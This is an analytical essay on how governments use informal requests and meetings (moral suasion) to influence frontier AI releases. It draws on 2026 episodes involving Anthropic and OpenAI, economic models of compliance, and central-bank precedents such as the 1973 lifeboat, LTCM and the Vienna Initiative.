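# Moral suasion and informal meetings as a way to govern frontier AI releases

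## What moral suasion is and how it reached AI in 2026

Moral suasion is an authority's attempt to change what firms do by appeal, advice or request, without using a binding power. Central banks have used it on commercial banks for generations, and in 2026 the US government began using it on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. On 7 April the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of some of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice to warn them about Mythos, a new model from the AI company Anthropic that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. They issued no rule or order, and Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) made the meeting public later that week. Over the next three months other officials objected when Anthropic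 wanted to give more companies access to Mythos, asked its rival OpenAI to hold back a launch and, after a refusal by Anthropic, resorted to a binding order. Anyone who makes, answers or later judges such a request has to consider whether it can achieve what a rule would.

Moral suasion is "moral" because it appeals to a firm's responsibility for something larger than its own profit. Economists call it "pure" when officials rely on that appeal alone, and "impure" when they can also threaten the firm, openly or implicitly. In economic policy it is nearly always impure. When President John F. Kennedy denounced U.S. Steel for raising prices in 1962, he had no power to set the price of steel, but his administration could move defence contracts to other mills and open antitrust inquiries, and it began to do both. The company withdrew the increase within days. Americans also call the practice jawboning,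 a word critics favour and lawyers use when they suspect the pressure amounts to coercion.

To judge a particular case, one needs to know the backstop, meaning the binding power officials could use if the firm refused, and the counterfactual, meaning what the firm would have done if nobody had asked. The counterfactual is clear for U.S. Steel, which had already announced the increase, but much harder to determine for Mythos. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". But Anthropic had said it was withholding the model because it feared misuse by hackers, so Hassett's remark doesn't establish how much the officials influenced the decision.

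### From information to rule

The steps between telling a firm something and binding a whole industry differ in whom they bind, what a firm risks by refusing, and how much the public sees.

| Step | Whom it binds | What follows a refusal | Does the public see the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Nobody | Nothing, since officials ask for nothing | Only if someone present talks |
| Request | Nobody | Nothing in law, though officials may reach for a backstop | Sometimes, often through the press |
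| Pledge | The signers, by reputation only | Embarrassment | The promise, yes; the bargaining behind it, seldom |
| Supervisory guidance | Nobody formally | Criticism from the firm's examiners | Yes |
| Company-specific order | One named firm | Legal penalties | Not necessarily |
| Rule | Every firm of the kind it covers | Legal penalties | Yes, usually with a record that courts can review |

The April meeting was a convening, which is a meeting that officials call to inform firms or ask something of them outside any formal procedure. By Hassett's account, it belongs on the lowest step. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying that Bessent and Powell went through the cyber risks with the bankers "to make sure that they were aware of them". Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg gave a second purpose, to make sure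 that the banks were taking precautions, which moves the meeting some way towards a request. The blogger karpf wrote in *The Mythos Deferral* that the convening "had no enforcement tail". That is true of the meeting itself, but it is less certain that the banks faced no risk of enforcement, since the Federal Reserve's examiners inspect them.

Officials can ask a firm to do something that no law requires. In June two White House offices asked OpenAI to open its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

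A pledge is a promise that firms publish, usually at a government's prompting, with no legal penalty for breaking it. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed one at the White House. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and explains that "super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes four points centred on independent audits and internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding", and CBS News used both that phrase and "voluntary" in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Because the text is public, outsiders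 can check a signer's conduct against it, which they can rarely do with a request made over the telephone.

Supervisory guidance is a regulator's written statement of what it expects, and it is not legally binding. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, issued guidance on how banks should test the mathematical models behind their lending and trading. A bank that departed from the guidance broke no law, but examiners could still tell it that its controls were weak, and they would return for later examinations. No US federal agency examines frontier AI developers in this way.

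On 12 June the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a binding order telling a single company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown reports in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the letter covered access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such letters appeal to officials because the licence requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Commerce had earlier used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

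The department did not have to publish its reasons either. The letter stayed secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Two days later, four members of Congress from both parties asked Commerce for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to Rep. Sam Liccardo's office (*Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Moving from guidance to an order therefore adds force but may reduce openness. The order could, however, be challenged in court, which a request seldom can, and one of Anthropic's customers sued.

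In rulemaking, an agency makes a binding general rule by a set procedure, which in the United States usually includes public notice, comment and court review. An imperfect example is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, with which the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of advanced models. The rule applied to exporters generally and the Commerce Department published its reasons, but export control law allowed the department to issue the rule before taking comments. Even a binding rule may not have an effect. Mayer Brown notes that the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing this one.

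Officials can cover much of this distance in a few days. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model, and issued the order only because the company refused. Rozenshtein also reports Anthropic's position that the flaw was narrow and exposed minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. The request to OpenAI became public thirteen days after the order. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. No law obliged OpenAI to agree, but it had just watched a competitor lose two products. Fear may not fully explain its cooperation, though, because the source who spoke to Axios said OpenAI was already cooperating on the release before the order against Anthropic.

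Trump had meanwhile tried to formalise the government's requests. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), signed on 2 June, he told several agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show new models to the government early. He specified that nothing in that section authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Developers can stay out of the framework, and the order leaves existing legal powers, including export controls, unchanged. Officials could therefore make requests of all developers and use legal powers against individual firms, but they had no general rule on releases.

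### How developers release a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The executive order uses a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", which is based only on hacking ability, so a model that led the world in medicine could fall outside it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after classified tests of their cyber capabilities.

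Developers have several ways of letting people use such a model, and a request means something different for each.

In a restricted preview, the developer gives a few organisations access to the model, promising nothing further. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April through Project Glasswing, in which companies such as Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase were to secure important software before other developers' models caught up.

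A staged release also begins with chosen users, but the developer intends to open the model to everyone later. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners", the usual name for organisations that may use a model before its general release. It told the government who they were and planned to reach ordinary ChatGPT users within weeks. A staged release differs from a restricted preview only in the plan for wider access, which can change.

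General access lets anyone who signs up use a model that stays on the company's servers. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to general access on 9 June as a public version with extra cybersecurity safeguards. It had tested the model with the government beforehand and received the government's approval, a person close to the company said in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

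A developer can also publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a private copy, and nobody can recall the copies, so a request from officials is useful only before publication. If a model runs on the company's own servers, a request can also work after launch, because the company can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did within hours on 12 June. A request about publishing weights also depends on the developer caring what Washington thinks, and some of the strongest competition for American companies comes from Chinese models with published weights.

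### Who asks and who tests

- The Treasury is the US finance ministry, and under the June order it also leads work on a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws.
- The Federal Reserve is the US central bank, and it supervises large banks through its own examiners.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's standards institute, tests models under agreements with developers, which according to MeriTalk now include Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.
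- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government and was one of the two offices that made the request to OpenAI.
- The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's body for testing advanced models, and it depends on developers for access to them.
- The Super Intelligence Force is a US task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, as Ruberry (2026) describes in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

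### What officials may be after

Officials who call a company in may want it to delay a release. A delay gives others time to repair their systems, and outsiders can see whether it has happened. But a delay is temporary, and OpenAI agreed to one lasting a matter of weeks.

Officials may instead want to control who learns of a capability or who gets to use it, and the dispute is then over which organisations to include. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to the users of Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. Its reasons were security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick loosened the June order, he named the organisations that could have Mythos 5 back and reserved the right to change the list "at any time",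 according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Under the executive order, developers who take part would give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. An earlier draft had 90 days, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

A third purpose is to get other firms to adopt a tool or a defence. The developer is hardly the target here. Bessent and Powell were speaking to banks, and the Treasury's clearinghouse is meant for the operators of critical infrastructure. There are many such firms, the work costs them money, and officials cannot easily check from outside whether they have done it.

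These purposes can conflict, because every bank or power company that gets a model like Mythos can fix its own software sooner but also becomes one more place from which the capability might leak. The administration was drawn to both purposes in the same month. Less than two weeks before the news that it opposed access for the 70 additional companies, the administration was itself seeking wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

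### The events of 2026 in order

- 7 April: Bessent and Powell warned bank chiefs about Mythos at the Treasury.
- 10 April: The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks about the same model.
- 17 April: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met officials at the White House.
- 29 April: The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos.
- 21 May: The White House postponed the signing of its executive order on advanced AI.
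- 2 June: Trump signed the order, with a voluntary framework for early government access.
- 9 June: Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide.
- 18 June: Four members of Congress asked the department to explain its decision.
- 25 June: News broke that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.
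- 26 June: OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners.
- 26 June: The Commerce Department allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- By 3 July: The department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
- 9 July: OpenAI's date for the general release of GPT-5.6, reportedly with White House clearance, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.
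- 29 September: Six companies signed the White House accord.
- 4 October: Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose report is due by 1 February 2027.

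## Judging whether a request will be obeyed

In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6, while Anthropic, according to David Sacks, refused to repair or withdraw Fable 5. No law required either company to do what officials asked. Economists have tried since the 1960s to explain why firms sometimes comply with such requests, and most of them point to self-interest rather than conscience.

### Threats and favours

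J. T. Romans gave one of the two classic accounts in *Moral Suasion as an Instrument of Economic Policy* (American Economic Review, 1966). Romans thought that impure moral suasion works when officials can make firms expect to lose more by refusing than by complying. This requires public support for the policy, since officials find it hard to punish a firm for defying an unpopular request. There also have to be few firms, so that officials can see who has refused and each firm expects them to notice. In Romans's example, the Bank of England had five large banks to persuade and could do it by talking, while the Federal Reserve faced so many banks that it needed legal controls to achieve the same ends.

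Romans also explained that the method is unfair because officials do not penalise refusal systematically, as a court or a tax office would. A firm that complies bears a cost that a firm ignoring the request may avoid, so the request works like a tax on cooperation. Romans still thought partly successful suasion could be useful if the alternatives were to do nothing or to act at great expense.

In *A Theory of "Moral" Suasion* (Canadian Journal of Economics, 1978), Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe explained commercial banks' cooperation with the central bank as an exchange of favours. Economists had usually attributed it to altruism or fear of sanctions. If Breton and Wintrobe are right, a bank that complies today expects something in return and will stop complying if the central bank doesn't deliver.

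Threats and favours can work together. *Open Mouth Operations* (Jonung, 2023) examines the confidential minutes of about 160 meetings between Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, and the commercial banks from 1956 to 1973. The Riksbank threatened the banks with legislation several times. It also approved the interest rates that the banks agreed among themselves, and this approval held their cartel together and kept competitors out.

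A later study, *The invisible hand of the government* by Ongena, Popov and Van Horen, allows a sharper test. It followed 46 domestic and 14 foreign banks in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain through the worst of the euro area's debt crisis, up to September 2012. The researchers reasoned that a government in trouble presses its banks hardest to buy bonds in months when it has a lot of old debt to replace. Italy had €62.7 billion to replace in September 2011 and only €15.7 billion a month later. Earlier governments had largely fixed those dates years before, so the timing did not depend on how many bonds the banks wanted at that moment. In the heavy months of the crisis, domestic banks increased their holdings of the local government's bonds by 7.1 percentage points more than foreign banks did. The two groups did not diverge in this way outside the crisis.

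The effect was strongest among banks that had already received government support, and among banks that were small or short of capital. State ownership and political ties made no difference. Ongena and colleagues concluded that weak banks were repaying a favour or hoping for one, which fits Breton and Wintrobe well. But the researchers inferred the pressure from the purchases and had no record of what officials said to the banks. Domestic banks also had their own reason to buy, because a failed bond auction would have raised their borrowing costs.

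### A condition for one firm

Both accounts fit into one inequality. A firm complies with a request when

b + q × s > c

The private benefit of complying, b, is whatever the firm gains by doing what officials ask, such as time to fix a flaw, a better reputation or a favour in return. The cost of complying, c, is what the firm gives up, such as sales lost during a delay. If the firm refuses, officials may use the backstop. The firm's estimate of the chance that they will is q, and its loss if they do is s, so the expected loss from refusing is q × s. Romans's threats are therefore part of q × s, and Breton and Wintrobe's favours are part of b.

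Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials ask a developer to delay a launch by four weeks. The delay would cost the developer $50 million in sales (c) but give it time to repair the model's safeguards, a benefit it values at $10 million (b). A refusal might lead to an order that shuts the model down, at a cost of $200 million (s). If the developer puts the chance of such an order (q) at 10%, b + q × s is $30 million, which is less than c, so it refuses. At 25%, b + q × s is $60 million, so it complies. The turning point is q = (c − b) / s, which here is 40 / 200, or 20%.

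Officials can get agreement without threatening more by asking for less time. If they ask for two weeks instead of four, and this halves the lost sales to 25 while leaving enough time for the repairs, the turning point falls to 15 / 200, or 7.5%. But if a competitor launches during the four weeks and takes customers, raising c to 90, the developer will refuse unless it puts the chance of an order above 40%.

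When b alone is larger than c, the firm would have done the same without being asked, so its compliance is not evidence that the request worked. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos in April may be an example, since the company gave its own reason for it. Anyone using the inequality should also choose values for its four quantities before the firm answers, because values chosen afterwards can be made to fit any outcome.

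Environmental economists have studied how the likelihood of legislation affects voluntary agreements, because governments often ask polluters for voluntary cuts while holding a law in reserve. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a single polluting firm and found that an agreement that benefits both always exists, but that a likelier law generally brings a larger cut. Even when legislation is unlikely, a firm may therefore sign an agreement that requires little of it, so officials should read what the firm has promised before counting its signature as a success.

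A government can back a request with a threat other than legislation. Segerson and Wu (2006), who studied pollution from scattered sources, found that their results held when the government threatened to reduce subsidies instead.

Firms can also try to lower q, the chance of legislation. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) treats q as an outcome of the model instead of fixing it in advance. A firm that lobbies successfully against a law makes the next request easier to refuse. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) suggests that voluntary agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already ruled out a tax. In those cases, q is close to zero before officials make a request.

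### Rivals and the weight on the future

The inequality covers one firm at a time, but what a firm loses by complying depends on what its competitors do. A developer might gladly hold back a risky model if its rival did the same, but refuse to do so alone. Game theorists study this as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly.

Suppose two developers each finish a new model every few months, and officials ask both to hold back every time. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3 for that round. If both release, each gets 1. If only one releases, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, releasing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0. Both therefore release and get 1, although both would have preferred 3.

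Repeating the game can sustain the better result, in which both developers hold back. Suppose each developer holds back as long as the other always has, and releases in every round after a breach. Let w be the value today of a payoff in the next round, as a fraction of the same payoff now. A developer that breaks ranks gains 5 − 3 = 2 immediately, but in every later round it earns 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2 each time. The weights on the later rounds are w, w², w³ and so on, which add up to w / (1 − w), so the total loss is worth 2 × w / (1 − w) today. This equals the gain of 2 when w = 0.5, so holding back lasts only if w is at least 0.5. The same threshold can be found by dividing the immediate gain from breaking ranks by the difference between the payoffs from releasing alone and both releasing, which gives (5 − 3) / (5 − 1).

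If an outsider ignores the request and sells a similar model, the two developers that hold back lose customers to it, and the value of jointly holding back falls from 3 to 1.5. A developer that stops holding back then gains 3.5 at once and loses only 0.5 in each later round. The threshold becomes (5 − 1.5) / (5 − 1) = 0.875.

The weight w reflects both the developer's patience and the chance of another round. A developer that values next round's payoff at 95% of today's, and sees a 90% chance of another comparable decision, has a w of 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. It would hold back its release unless there were an outsider.

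This version leaves the payoff for releasing alone at 5, though an outsider would probably reduce that too. If it fell to 3.5, the threshold would be (3.5 − 1.5) / (3.5 − 1) = 0.8, still far above 0.5. If holding back together were worth 1 or less, no amount of patience would sustain it.

A backstop helps, but less when there is an outsider. Suppose officials would punish a developer that releases alone, and the expected penalty of 1 reduces the value of doing so to 4. Without an outsider, the threshold drops from 0.5 to about 0.33. With an outsider, it drops only from 0.875 to about 0.83.

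With more than two firms, some may stay out of an agreement and leave the others to comply. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a joint pollution target to avoid a tax, and found that a sub-group of firms still gains by joining even though others free-ride. Partial participation helps less with AI than with pollution. The air is cleaner if half the factories in an industry cut their emissions, but attackers can get a hacking capability if even one developer publishes it, however many others hold it back.

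### A checklist

These results suggest six questions to ask before making a request, or when judging one later.

- Are the firms few? Officials need to know whom to ask and to notice who refuses.
- Will the same parties deal with each other again? A firm gets its favour, or its punishment, only in a later round.
- Is the request cheap for the firm? A shorter delay or a narrower restriction may do more than a stronger threat.
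- Can others see whether the firm has complied? If rivals notice a breach only after two rounds, the developer that breaks ranks earns 5 twice, and the threshold in the example rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.
- Is the backstop credible? The firm has to believe that officials can use it and that they would be willing to.
- Can an outsider undercut the firms that comply? Officials can shorten a request or strengthen a threat, but they may have no hold at all over a firm abroad.

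### Frontier AI against the checklist

At the end of 2026 the strongest public models come from only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The count rises to six if it includes Meta and xAI, which signed the White House accord, and Microsoft, which has agreed to let CAISI test its models. Either count is close to the number of large British banks in Romans's example.

Frontier developers also deal with the government often. Anthropic released Mythos in April and two more models by June, so a developer that refuses one request can expect another within months. That should make w high. But if a developer believes that the first company to reach some decisive capability will stay ahead for good, it has little reason to care about later rounds, and its w could be very low.

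The two requests of June placed very different burdens on the companies. OpenAI faced a wait of about two weeks before its general release. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and would have had to change or withdraw Fable 5, which customers were already using. It may also have thought an order unlikely, since the Commerce Department had used "is-informed" letters to block sales of chips. The inequality therefore fits both companies' responses, though only in hindsight.

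Officials asked the two companies separately, but a developer that delays a release alone loses customers to its rivals. Each company would have had less to lose by agreeing if officials had made the same request of every leading developer. The banks the Riksbank dealt with knew that their competitors faced the same requests, and Jonung found that they insisted on equal treatment with other lenders.

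Outsiders can see whether a developer has delayed a general release, but they can much less easily see who is using a restricted preview or what the developer does with a model inside the company. Developers will be more likely to obey a request about either of these if it comes with reporting or an audit.

AI contracts are among the things the government can give or withhold. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Those sums are modest next to what the largest of these companies earn from private customers, so the threat of losing a contract is probably weak unless other buyers would follow the government's lead.

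Officials can also offer early information, including the results of classified tests and warnings about attacks on a developer's systems. The most valuable may be a signal before launch that the government won't object. Such a signal became less valuable in June, when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after a launch that the government had reportedly approved. If Breton and Wintrobe are right that suasion is an exchange, a developer that remembers this will expect less in return for complying next time, and its b will be smaller.

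Export licences are the strongest backstop. The letter of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Using this power also had a drawback for the government, because American customers lost access. Developers could draw opposite conclusions from the episode, because the government showed that it would use the power, which raises q, but the restrictions lasted only about three weeks, which lowers s.

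The threat of legislation worked on the Swedish banks, but it is less convincing to AI developers. Trump's June executive order left early access voluntary, so a developer that refuses has little reason to expect a general licensing rule from this administration.

The last question on the checklist has the least favourable answer, because the best open-weight models (those with published weights) are Chinese, and their developers have no Pentagon contracts to lose. These models trail the leading American ones by some months. A delay of two or four weeks is shorter than that lag, so an American company that agrees to it loses little to Chinese rivals. If officials want a capability kept from the public for a year, they are closer to the version of the game in which holding back is worth 1.5, because by then an open-weight model may offer much the same thing. The lag therefore sets a rough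 limit on how long a request can be useful. The limit is rough because officials usually worry about one capability, such as hacking, and Chinese models may trail by less there than they do overall.

Officials can try to lengthen the lag by restricting the sale of advanced chips, as the Commerce Department has done with China. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose going much further by limiting the largest training runs everywhere, which would involve tracking chips from the factory to the data centre and building limits into the hardware. They warn that firms will ignore rules that aren't enforced, and will secretly get round enforcement unless compliance is verified. Such a regime could bind the outsiders that a request from Washington cannot reach, but only if other governments joined it, and Al Ramiah and colleagues do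 not assume the political will exists.

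## What central banks achieved in emergencies

Moral suasion should work better in a financial emergency than in most situations, because the authority is asking a few firms that expect to deal with it again for one action each, and it learns within days who has complied. Officials in Britain, the United States and continental Europe made such requests five times between 1973 and 2009. The results depended less on the officials' legal powers than on whether the firms themselves stood to lose if nobody acted.

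### Rescues that the firms had reason to join

In November 1973 London and County Securities, a small British lender that took deposits from the public, could no longer renew its market borrowing. Depositors began to withdraw money from similar firms, the "secondary" or "fringe" banks, which had lent heavily to property developers and which the Bank of England did not supervise. The Bank asked the English and Scottish clearing banks, the large banks that ran most ordinary accounts, to lend jointly to the fringe banks. They agreed immediately, according to the Bank's own history, *The secondary banking crisis and the Bank of England's support operations* (1978).

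The committee that ran this "lifeboat" first met on 28 December 1973, chaired by the Bank of England's Deputy Governor. It helped only firms that seemed solvent, held significant deposits from the public and had no institutional shareholder that could be expected to save them. The clearing bank closest to each firm investigated it. Members usually shared the risk according to their size, with the Bank of England taking 10%. Borrowers paid a market rate plus a margin.

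The clearing banks gave up little at first. Most of the money leaving the fringe had moved to them, so they were lending back deposits they had just received. Their foreign business also depended on confidence in British banking. The Bank's legal power to compel them was weak. Under an Act of 1946 it could give bankers binding directions if the Treasury authorised it, but the Treasury first had to declare who counted as a "banker" for this purpose, and it had never done so.

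The clearing banks became unwilling to commit more money as the cost rose. Property prices fell in 1974, and some firms that had seemed only short of cash turned out to be insolvent. The clearing banks refused to cover depositors in those firms, citing their duty to their own shareholders, and the Bank of England bore that cost alone. By August the lifeboat's commitments were approaching £1,200 million, about 40% of the clearing banks' capital and reserves. The clearing banks decided to commit no more because they feared that investors would start to doubt them too. The fear was reasonable, since one of them, National Westminster, had to deny in December that it was receiving the Bank of England's support. The Bank of England supplied the further lending, and the total peaked at £1,285 million in March 1975.

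Eight of the 26 firms in the lifeboat had collapsed by May 1975. The other 18 were still trading three years later, some of them under new owners. A Treasury minister, Edmund Dell, told the House of Commons that depositors in the assisted companies had lost nothing, according to Hansard (1975), the record of its debates. The Bank was judging its own operation when it called it "wholly successful" in preserving confidence, but none of the clearing banks failed because of the panic.

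The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had no comparable backstop in September 1998, because the Fed did not supervise hedge funds. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a heavily indebted hedge fund, had lost more than 90% of its capital since January and was days from failure. The New York Fed invited the fund's main creditors and trading partners to discuss a response. If LTCM had defaulted, they would all have tried to sell the same kinds of assets at once, and each would have recovered less. GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000), a letter from Congress's auditors, cites New York Fed and industry officials who described the New York Fed's role as that of an "honest broker". Haubrich, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, likewise attributes the restructuring to the creditors, who worked it out at the New York Fed's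 offices.

Fourteen firms put in about $3.6 billion and acquired 90% of the fund. Eleven paid $300 million each, Société Générale paid $125 million, and Lehman Brothers and Paribas paid $100 million each. Bear Stearns, which processed LTCM's trades, declined to pay anything, saying this role already exposed it enough. It therefore benefited from calmer markets at its competitors' expense, the unfairness Romans described. The others could tolerate this because they could raise the sum they needed without Bear Stearns.

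The New York Fed's contribution is harder to measure than the money. On the day of the deal, the investor Warren Buffett, Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG jointly offered to buy the fund, but the offer lapsed within hours. LTCM might have found a rescuer without the creditors' meeting, though probably not on terms its managers liked.

The Vienna Initiative of 2009 began with a request from Western European banking groups, which owned many of the banks in central, eastern and southeastern Europe and financed them from home. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, each group had a reason to withdraw its money before the others did, although a general withdrawal would have ruined the economies in which they had all invested. In November six of the groups, including Raiffeisen, UniCredit and Société Générale, wrote to the European Commission and the chair of the G20 to urge coordinated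 action. The International Monetary Fund and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), a development bank with investments across the region, brought them together with governments and supervisors. In *Global financial crisis*, the former EBRD officials Berglöf and Nagy Mohacsi attribute the initiative's success less to legal authority than to "aligned incentives" and the gravity of the situation.

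Seventeen banks joined and signed letters, country by country, promising to keep their money in the region and support their subsidiaries there. In return they could draw on €24.5 billion from the EBRD, the European Investment Bank and the World Bank, provided they accepted monitoring and put more capital into the subsidiaries. A bank that refused to sign broke no law but gave up the money. Breton and Wintrobe's idea of an exchange of favours describes this well, except that the parties put the exchange in writing.

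*Taming the herd?* (De Haas and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the signatories behaved differently by comparing credit growth at more than 350 banks in emerging Europe. The banks were domestic, foreign with owners who had joined the initiative, or foreign with owners who had not. Domestic and foreign banks both cut lending sharply, but the foreign banks in the initiative were relatively stable lenders. The study found no evidence that these banks protected the countries named in their letters by cutting more deeply elsewhere.

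The banks chose whether to sign, however, so the letters may not have caused the whole difference. Glocker and Url (2025), in *The Vienna Initiative as a Signaling Mechanism*, found that banks with weaker balance sheets were more likely to join. Weak banks would normally cut lending more, which would make the comparison understate the initiative's effect. But banks that already meant to stay in the region gave up least by promising to stay, which would make the comparison overstate it. Boris Vujčić, the governor of Croatia's central bank and chairman of the initiative, wrote in the European Investment Bank's *Ten years of the Vienna Initiative* (2019) that staying was in the banks' own best interest, and that nobody will ever find out what would have happened without the initiative.

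Other studies reached roughly similar conclusions. Glocker and Url cite work by Cetorelli and Goldberg, who found that credit fell less in the countries the initiative covered, and by Adams-Kane and colleagues, who found that lending contracted despite the initiative. These findings can both be true if the initiative slowed the fall but could not stop it. Glocker and Url studied the daily share prices of 55 Western European banks. They found that before the initiative, investors had tended to treat the banks that later joined as a single bad risk, and that its announcements weakened this tendency.

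The effect may not have lasted. *Vienna Initiative*, by the campaign group Bankwatch, reports that western banks withdrew about $35 billion from eastern Europe in the third quarter of 2011, months before their commitments were due to expire, and that many observers feared the banks had abandoned those commitments.

### A gesture at the discount window

The Federal Reserve lends directly to banks through its discount window. Many banks avoid it because investors who hear of a loan may conclude that the borrower is in trouble, a problem economists call stigma. In August 2007, when banks were struggling to borrow for more than a few days, the Fed tried to reduce this stigma. On 17 August it cut the surcharge over its target interest rate from 1 percentage point to 0.5 and offered loans of up to 30 days. Euromoney's *Friday August 17* describes a conference call that morning between Fed officials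 and the heads of leading financial firms, and a campaign over the following days to get large banks to borrow whether or not they needed the money.

On 22 August Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wachovia announced that they had each borrowed $500 million from the Fed. The Fed could not order them to borrow, but doing so was cheap. Paying half a percentage point more than the rate available elsewhere would have cost a bank about $200,000 over a month. Three of the four added in a joint statement that they could borrow elsewhere "on more favorable terms" (UPI, *4 big U.S. banks use Fed's discount window*, 2007). The statement protected their reputations but undermined the example they were setting, because investors who know that one bank borrowed only to set an example learn nothing new about the next bank that borrows because it has to.

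Few banks followed. *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2011) found little borrowing at the window in the rest of 2007. The paper measured the stigma using the Term Auction Facility, which the Fed opened that December and in which banks bid for loans against the same collateral. A bank that feared no stigma had no reason to bid above the window's rate, because it could get the same loan at the window and could also repay it early. Yet more than half of the participating banks bid above that rate between December 2007 and September 2008, and on average banks were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points more to avoid the window. The paper also found no sign that a bank became less reluctant to use the window after more of its peers had borrowed there, which is the effect the Fed had been counting on in August.

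Stigma may not be the whole explanation. Scott (2026), in *Stigma and the Discount Window*, argues that banks may avoid the window because they can borrow on better terms elsewhere. Armantier and other co-authors argued in 2008 that banks still had cheaper sources of money in the autumn of 2007. Better terms elsewhere could explain why banks borrowed little from the window after August, but not why they later bid more than the window's rate for an equivalent loan.

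The auctions drew heavy demand from the start. Banks approached the Fed as a group and received the money three days later, and a fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners, so nobody could pick out one bidder as desperate. The Fed got banks to borrow by redesigning the facility, after four prominent volunteers had failed to persuade them by example.

### The meeting of 13 October 2008

On 12 October 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson phoned the heads of nine large financial firms and asked them to come to Washington the next day. He wanted all nine to sell shares to the government, for a total of $125 billion. SIGTARP's *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009), an audit by the inspector general for the bailout fund, describes what followed in detail. The meeting began at 3 p.m., with the chair of the Federal Reserve and other regulators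 present. Treasury staff had set aside nine private offices for the executives to call their boards. By 6:25 p.m. all nine had signed.

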